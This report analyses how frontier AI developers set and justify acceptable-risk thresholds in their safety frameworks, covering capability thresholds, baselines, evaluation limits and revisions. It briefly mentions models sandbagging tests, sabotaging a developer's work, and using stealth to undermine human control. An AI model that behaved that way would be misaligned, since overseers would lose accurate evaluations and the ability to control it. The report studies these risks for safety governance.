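# Acceptable-risk thresholds in AI developers' safety policies: who sets them and how they are justified

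## What an acceptable level of risk is, and how the idea entered AI safety policies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since September 2023, a growing number of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on the severe harms their models might help cause and what the company will do to prevent them. Most frameworks cover the danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. Many also cover models that speed up AI development by doing the work of expert AI researchers. Companies differ on how bad a harm must be to count as severe. Anthropic (2023) gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

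No developer promises to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm to zero. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of such harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, uses almost the same words to define this whole class of documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of the published frameworks. A footnote to the definition says that there is no consensus, and no clear framework, for determining what an "acceptable level" of risk is. What these policies promise therefore depends largely on how each company defines the term.

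### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower that risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy). Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

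An invented example shows how the terms fit together. Suppose that a model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen, and that without safeguards the chance of such a release is 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer adds safeguards that stop 95% of attempts. One attempt in twenty still gets through, so the residual risk is

1/1,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 1/20,000 a year.

This step relies on the assumption that the attempts that get through are no more dangerous than the ones the safeguards stop. That may well be false, because people skilled enough to evade a filter may also be more skilled in the laboratory. If the 5% who get through accounted for half of the original danger, the residual risk would be 1 in 2,000, ten times higher.

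Even if the figure of 1 in 20,000 a year is correct, it doesn't establish whether the risk is acceptable. If a release would kill a thousand people, the expected toll is one death every twenty years; if it would kill ten million, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year. If ten developers each run a model with this residual risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is about 1 in 2,000 a year. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on what people gain from the model, and whether those who gain are the ones in danger. The 95% figure describes only the developer's safeguards. To make an acceptance decision, the formal judgement that residual risk is low enough to continue developing, using or releasing the model, the developer must also decide how much risk it may impose on others.

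Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the figure substantially. Suppose the total risk from people misusing a new model is 1 in 20,000 a year, and one in five of those who would succeed in causing harm with it could have done so with only textbooks and search engines. Compared with a world without AI, the model adds a risk of 1 in 25,000 a year. If a rival's model is already on the market and four in five of those people could have succeeded with its help, the same new model with the same safeguards adds only 1 in 100,000 a year.

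Developers' frameworks use different baselines. According to the passages quoted in METR's comparison, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Neither baseline shifts when a competitor releases something more dangerous, as it would if it included competitors' current models.

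### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use numerical limits of this kind.

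A capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains a typical one, the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold must have safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights by non-state attackers. The rule includes no probability. Anthropic says it intends the required safeguards to reduce the risk to acceptable levels, so the threshold implies an acceptable level of risk but does not state it.

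In the invented example, a risk threshold might allow at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of a release that kills a thousand people. The model would fail because its risk is 1 in 20,000. Under a capability threshold, the developer would ask whether the model can guide a novice through making the pathogen and, if it can, whether the safeguards meet the standard set for that case. Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts might pass. The same model could therefore meet the capability rule and fail the risk rule, unless someone had set the safeguard standard to keep the risk within the 1 in 50,000 limit.

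Koessler and her co-authors recommend roughly this approach. They consider risk thresholds more principled but think estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, whereas developers can test what a model is able to do. Under their proposal, a company first decides how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back under. The company bases day-to-day decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. One danger they see in risk thresholds is that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Koessler and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and that it was unclear whether their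 capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

### Grounds for calling a level acceptable

The problem of justifying a level of risk is much older than AI. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) addressed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and their book *Acceptable Risk* followed in 1981. Their work distinguishes three ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable: relying on expert judgement, comparing the risk with those society already tolerates, and formally weighing costs and benefits. A fourth way is to seek the consent of the people exposed to the risk.

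The argument for expert judgement is that specialists know the hazard and that, where data are scarce, there may be little else to rely on. AI developers use it heavily. Anthropic chose the capabilities in version 2.2 of its safety policy based on commissioned research, conversations with domain experts and other companies, input from forecasters, and internal discussion. Yet knowing how likely a harm is does not qualify anyone to say how much of it other people should bear. In *Acceptable Risk*, an article with the same title as the earlier book, Fischhoff (1994) adds that risk professionals cannot claim to know accurately what the public wants, because they have irregular contact with the public, live differently from it, and disagree among themselves about what it wants.

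Fischhoff objects to comparison with tolerated risks, which seems to avoid this difficulty by taking its standard from what people already put up with. He argues that people accept courses of action with risks attached, such as driving somewhere, rather than risks in isolation. The same driver will take a larger risk to pass a slow car, or a smaller one by postponing the trip home until well after the bars close. A level that is reasonable for one activity can be far too high for another with fewer benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency encountered this problem in the 1980s, when it surveyed a range of health risks and existing standards and could find no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Marginal risk is a similar justification with an additional weakness, because the existence of a danger in the baseline world does not show that anybody has accepted it.

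Formal cost-benefit analysis includes what the comparison leaves out. An analyst adds up the expected harms and the expected gains, and the technology passes if the gains are larger. Anthropic appeals to something similar when it writes that it "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" in setting its required safeguards. The method exposes the analyst's assumptions, at least when someone publishes the calculations. Fischhoff objects that the total conceals how a society can gain overall while some of its members lose badly. Economists have a standard defence, the potential Pareto improvement principle, which holds that an action is acceptable if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. The winners need not actually do so, and the principle may not satisfy the losers.

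Fischhoff appeals to consent, proposing that society should call a technology's risk acceptable only when each person gains more from the technology than they stand to lose. He contrasts a middle-aged worker who chooses to live beside a factory for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. A rule that caps the risk at the factory boundary treats the two alike, whereas Fischhoff's test distinguishes them because only the worker gets something in return.

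Fischhoff's principle is hard to apply. The direct method would be to ask everyone affected, but he argues that this cannot work. Toxins that spread through the atmosphere may reach every person on the planet, and finding out what trade-offs even one person would accept, on an informed basis, takes intensive interviewing. That leaves general guidance about the trade-offs most people would accept if someone asked them in a way they could understand. He concedes that his principle therefore serves people without fully consulting them, and he allows modest compromises to make it practicable. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's help could also reach everyone, including many people who had never used the chatbot.

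Different grounds for accepting a risk can lead to different conclusions about the same number. In the earlier example, the residual risk is 1 in 20,000 and the worst case is ten million deaths. Experts might call that risk the lowest that present safeguards can achieve. Someone who assumed that a comparable natural pandemic occurs once a century could point out that the model raises the total risk by only 0.5%. A cost-benefit analyst would weigh the 500 expected deaths a year against, say, 5,000 lives saved by faster medical research, and approve. Someone who will never receive the new medicines could still refuse, and on Fischhoff's test the refusal would count. Koessler and her co-authors note that the choice among such criteria reflects an ethical viewpoint that organisations rarely make explicit. They conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds,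 but this does not settle what the level should be.

### From a 2023 proposal to twelve frameworks

The idea of a safety framework comes from METR, then called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to deploy or to keep increasing capabilities until those measures improve. The developer would specify which test results count as a limit, what protections it needs, when it will run evaluations, how it will respond if capabilities exceed what its protections can handle (by pausing, if necessary), and how others can check that it is following the policy. METR hoped to win over both people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought such worries premature. If the tests were accurate,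 development would stop if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue.

METR did not offer this as a substitute for regulation. It expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves. It also allowed for a developer that kept scaling despite the danger because less careful competitors would not stop. The developer would first have to exhaust the alternatives and tell its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its scaling was no longer safe.

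Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's text appeared, and the company credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic's announcement described a series of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Models at the third level substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines or textbooks. Anthropic undertook not to deploy a model at that level if expert attackers testing it for the company could show "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk". The word "meaningful" leaves open much the same question as "acceptable", the term Anthropic used to sum up the whole policy in its October 2024 revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

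Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, setting out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to develop and deploy a model only if it assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model at all.

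The signatories agreed on some procedures for setting thresholds, but not on an acceptable level of risk or a basis for choosing one. Each company should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it decided on them. It should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks. These provisions are the closest the commitments come to justifying thresholds by consent, but their qualifications leave most of the choice with the company. A company may also base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of deployment, so it can comply without ever stating a likelihood of harm. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment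 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies have since joined the original sixteen signatories. The December 2025 version of METR's comparison counts twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gave a count of at least twelve, more than double the number at the start of that year. Six of the other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published no framework when METR compiled its list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had issued documents that METR does not count as equivalent.

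The twelve policies differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Nine contain capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none, on METR's reading), and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

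METR's count is from December 2025, and the documents it was based on have kept changing. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic alone has issued five more versions since the one METR compared. In the first of these, version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic changed the standard it applies to itself. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative rating of AI companies, still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

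## How developers write thresholds in terms of what a model can do

Most safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do but do not state how likely harm is. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, explains most clearly how a company sets such a limit. Google starts with a harm it considers severe, such as a biological attack, and traces the main foreseeable ways a model could bring it about. It then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for its main capability thresholds.

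Developing and using a biological weapon involves choosing or designing an agent, checking that it works, preparing it in a usable form, and then spreading it. Someone with a biology degree can do some of this unaided, and the threshold describes the part for which they would need the model.

Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as acceptable to develop and release, because such a model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to mass harm. But if the analysts overlook a way of causing mass harm, no threshold covers it, and a model that could contribute to harm in that way would still count as acceptable.

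OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets five conditions that an ability must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The outcome must also be out of reach with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement condition does not depend on how dangerous the ability is. OpenAI places abilities that it cannot yet test rigorously, or whose threat models it considers immature, in "research categories". These categories, which include help with nuclear weapons, do not have the High and Critical thresholds that trigger the company's main safeguards.

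### Tests that warn early

A threshold is of little use if the developer discovers that a model has crossed it only after release. Google therefore runs "early warning evaluations", tests of the specific dangerous abilities it has identified, and sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. The gap between the two has to cover whatever its models may gain before the next full assessment. If a single score could capture the ability, the alert threshold should be no higher than

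T − r × m,

where T is the score at the critical level, r the expected gain per month and m the number of months between assessments. With invented values of 80 points, 2 points a month and six months, the alert belongs at 68. If progress doubles in speed, it belongs at 56. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. Its framework contains no scores, so an outsider cannot work out how large the buffer is.

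When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google follows a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold.

The tests have to draw out a model's best performance, since people outside the company may try harder than the testers did. Google tries to allow for this by giving the model extra computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. Google does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that than it does, so it may also judge whether a model has reached the threshold by how fast its own research is moving.

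### One biological threshold in three policies

The three best-known developers all have a threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's two levels are High, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for abilities that create a new kind of danger. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

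| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
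| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full production cycle without human intervention | Not stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

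Because of these differences, the same model could reach one developer's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model can guide a student through growing a known pathogen but can't help with spreading it. It would reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns only the creation of a threat, but not Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which requires that the student also be able to deploy the weapon. Whether it reached Google's threshold would depend on how much harm a badly dispersed pathogen could be expected to do.

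Google's wording comes closest to a limit on risk, since expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity. But Google gives neither a probability nor a figure for "severe scale". For example, a model might create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack killing five million people, which is an expected harm of 5,000 deaths. One reader could call that severe, while another could say the model will almost certainly cause no harm. Whoever applies the threshold has to choose between these readings, and in doing so decides how much risk to tolerate.

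The wording of the other two policies leaves the same decision unstated. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic to a model that can "significantly help". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. If 10,000 people with the right training wanted to try, the first reading would add one capable attacker and the second would add 10,000.

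Anthropic's rewritten threshold for novel weapons is more definite. A model meets it if it can replace a specialist so rare that there are only, for example, a few hundred in the world. A well-funded team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of those people could then complete the whole project with the model instead. Biologists could use evidence to argue about whether a model can do this, which is harder to do with the word "significantly".

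The choice of baseline is another judgement built into a threshold's wording. An older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because more of the model's help counts as new. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons excludes whatever the best models of 2023 could already do, while a 2021 baseline like OpenAI's would include it. These baselines are fixed, but a company can still compare its model with current rivals later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

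### How large a harm has to be

A threshold built by working back from a harm should depend on the size of that harm. OpenAI has set that size differently in two documents. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean at least two of each, the Preparedness Framework's figures are at least about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money.

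OpenAI says the higher bar lets it give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, while its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. The second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, follows legal definitions. Oddly, the biological thresholds hardly differ between the two documents. Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High level almost word for word, including the references to novices and to tools available in 2021, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical level. If OpenAI had derived each threshold from its harm scale, a bar at least forty times lower should have produced a less demanding ability somewhere, because a poisoning that kills sixty people requires much less skill than an epidemic that kills thousands. The High level may already have been low enough to cover both cases, which would mean that the larger figure did not determine where OpenAI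 set the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths as an example of catastrophe. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic instead says that catastrophic risk refers generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that it uses the term in its plain meaning. The threshold for novel weapons has a more concrete reference point in COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The threshold for known weapons mentions only "catastrophic damages". Google distinguishes severe harm from "significant" harm without giving a figure for either.

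### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

Even with a precise threshold, developers still have to decide whether a model has reached it. Testers cannot have a model help someone build a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. These are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

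As models improve, they pass more of the substitute tests, and the results stop being reassuring before they can prove that a model is dangerous. This has already happened with tests of AI research ability. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second general assessment of its risks, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

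A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because better prompts or tools might have let it succeed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its research categories. Where testers cannot overcome it, OpenAI proposes assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability.

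One response is the "cannot rule out" rule, under which a developer treats a model as over a threshold when its tests cannot show that the model is under it. OpenAI says it has done this out of caution, even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It applied the rule to its Astra model on 7 August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the model as meeting the Critical threshold.

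Anthropic wrote a similar rule into version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for AI research. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone.

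The rule works best with a safety buffer, an allowance for how much better the model might do with more skilled prompting or further training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 framework for not mentioning one. It argues that tests naturally provide a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper bound, which a buffer would supply. The Frontier Governance Framework has since promised "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one, and acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

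Version 3.4 is also less strict about the burden of proof for AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That would be enough to meet the threshold under the older "cannot rule out" rule, but under the July text Anthropic itself has to conclude that the models crossed it.

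### Rewriting the line as models approach it

Developers have repeatedly revised their thresholds, often when their models were near or past them. Some revision is unavoidable because the first versions described abilities that no model had yet shown. But these revisions can also let a company avoid consequences it had promised to accept.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its Preparedness Framework and stopped tracking persuasion, where its recent models had already reached Medium, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it wanted two clear levels tied to specific commitments, and that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum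 LessWrong, concedes that the lower levels could be called non-functional, but defends them because they gave outsiders a scale for comparing models. Dropping Medium removed no safeguards for models at that level, since OpenAI already allowed itself to release them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that removing persuasion was correct. The charge that OpenAI moved its thresholds is therefore fairly weak, although the public lost an early sign that models were approaching High.

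A year later, Google added the kind of lower level that OpenAI had removed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 then introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe risks. Google says it added them to catch risks that appear at a lower level of ability and to respond in proportion. One new level covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control, so this threshold itself includes the rule about uncertain evidence.

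The new levels may or may not make the framework stricter, depending on how Google classifies its models. A model that would previously have reached no level may now face a review of its residual risk. But Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, only at the critical levels, so it could place a borderline model in the lower category and avoid that requirement. Google separates the two categories by the words "significant" and "severe" but gives no numbers for either.

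#### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The most closely watched revisions concern models that speed up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split this danger into two thresholds, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026 it found it hard to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the policy, and version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic writes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. This revision most resembles moving a threshold, because the entry-level one disappeared just as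 Anthropic was running out of evidence that its models were below it.

Version 3.0 described an acceleration that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified the first meaning.

Doubling the rate of AI progress, the reading Anthropic adopted, requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold, into one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.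 If AI doubles researchers' productivity and algorithmic progress doubles with it, algorithms improve ninefold in a year, which is two ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Effective scale then grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress rather than the two years required.

Anthropic called the update minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance, although the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes" meant to reflect the underlying intent. Its defence is reasonable as far as the danger goes, because safeguards fall behind when AI capabilities grow too fast, however productive the staff feel. Later that year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive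 as without AI. A few months before, with an earlier model, they had reported about half that gain. Informal polls are poor evidence, but the choice of meaning mattered in practice because even a heavily discounted figure would have exceeded a factor of two.

Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the threshold again. AI must still double the pace of progress compared with a world without it, but the new rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models. For example, if progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year and AI assistance restored it to the usual ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace (two threefold gains a year instead of one). Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI might only be offsetting other factors that slow progress, leaving the overall rate unchanged.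 The company says it wants to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, and concedes that this has proved hard to define.

Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", that more detailed threshold statements had replaced simpler ones. The July revision took effect one week before the date by which METR thinks the models may already have crossed a threshold.

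The more detailed threshold was still hard to apply. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version imply 1.97. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed, in remarks quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed in July.

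On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". The declaration weakens the suspicion that Anthropic had narrowed the definition so that nothing would ever meet it, but it does not address the complaint about the missing entry-level threshold, which would probably have given an earlier warning.

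The other developers set different thresholds for AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's acceleration level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company progressing at twice its former rate would reach Anthropic's threshold if AI were the likely cause, and might reach Google's, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's test.

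#### Novel weapons, and a proposal to measure ability in general

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its safety policy, saying that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". A threshold it had added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The current one covers help to much smaller teams and states far more clearly how much a model must help. It is also harder to reach in one respect, because a model must now carry a team through the whole project, from design to deployment. A model that greatly sped up one difficult stage might have counted under the 2025 wording, but it would now count only if that stage were the only reason the team needed a leading specialist.

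OpenAI's thresholds are due to change too. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra approached the Critical level. By December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI was also proposing that developers share a different kind of limit, based mainly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) combined with other evaluations. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit.

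Such a limit would not require agreement on what counts as "meaningful" help, and a company could not easily reinterpret it as a model approached it. But perplexity is not directly tied to any particular harm, so someone would still have to decide which value is dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measured its published values on internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

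## How a developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

After a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google and OpenAI have published the steps they follow, including the evidence their staff gather and the factors they weigh, but neither company states how much risk it would consider unacceptable.

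### Google's test for a model above a threshold

In version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), Google calls this step the "risk acceptance determination". A model that has reached none of the capability levels passes automatically. If a model has reached a level for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google applies one test to the safeguards around its release and another to the security of its weights.

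For the release test, staff first assemble safeguards such as refusal training, account moderation, identity checks and rewards for people who report weaknesses. They then try to break these safeguards and assess the residual risk. Google lists four main considerations:

- how well the safeguards work, for example how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its training)
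- how widely Google will release the model, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one
- what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers have protected them
- how often people have tried to misuse models of this ability, and how serious the results were

Google's staff may also consider how much the model could improve after the assessment and what would happen if someone disabled the safeguards. An internal governance body then reviews the assessment. Google releases the model only if this body finds that any increase in the likelihood of harm from the release would be acceptable.

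The invented pathogen example shows how these considerations affect an estimate. Suppose the original risk of 1 in 1,000 a year came from ten people who try to misuse the model each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a release. Safeguards that let 5% of attempts through leave a risk of

10 × 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/20,000 a year.

If Google limited the model to a group likely to contain only one such person, the risk would fall to 1 in 200,000. If incident reports showed that forty people were trying, it would rise to 1 in 5,000, and the safeguards would have to stop 98.75% of attempts to bring it back to 1 in 20,000. Google's list helps its staff decide whether an estimate should go up or down, but it doesn't specify which of these figures is low enough or require staff to calculate a figure.

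Past incidents are the least reliable of the four considerations when the harm is rare. If attacks happened on average once a decade, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. For a model with a new ability, even less of the history is relevant. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

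In its glossary, Google hints at what it means by an acceptable level of risk, saying that the relevant capability levels determine how far residual risk must fall. This could reasonably mean that safeguards must make a model that has reached a capability level about as safe as one that never did. For biological weapons, safeguards would have to bring the additional expected harm back below "severe scale", which Google does not quantify.

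#### What Google can do before the test applies

For misuse risks, the release test applies only to external deployment. Google may continue to develop a model above the biological threshold, and let employees use it, without first showing that its safeguards against misuse are adequate. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal effectively with the risk of misuse by insiders. Google must still secure the model's weights adequately. It may also give a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

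For models that can speed up AI research, Google must also judge the residual risk before "high-risk internal deployment", such as using a model to automate AI research or build the company's security systems. The assessment considers how the model tends to behave, because the danger includes a model acting against its developer's wishes. Further development is still exempt from the deployment test.

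Google uses a different test for a model that has reached only the lower level for stealth and situational awareness. It can accept the model if it concludes either that the safeguards are good enough or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option lets Google accept a model based on how it expects the model to behave, even if the safeguards would not contain a model that behaved worse.

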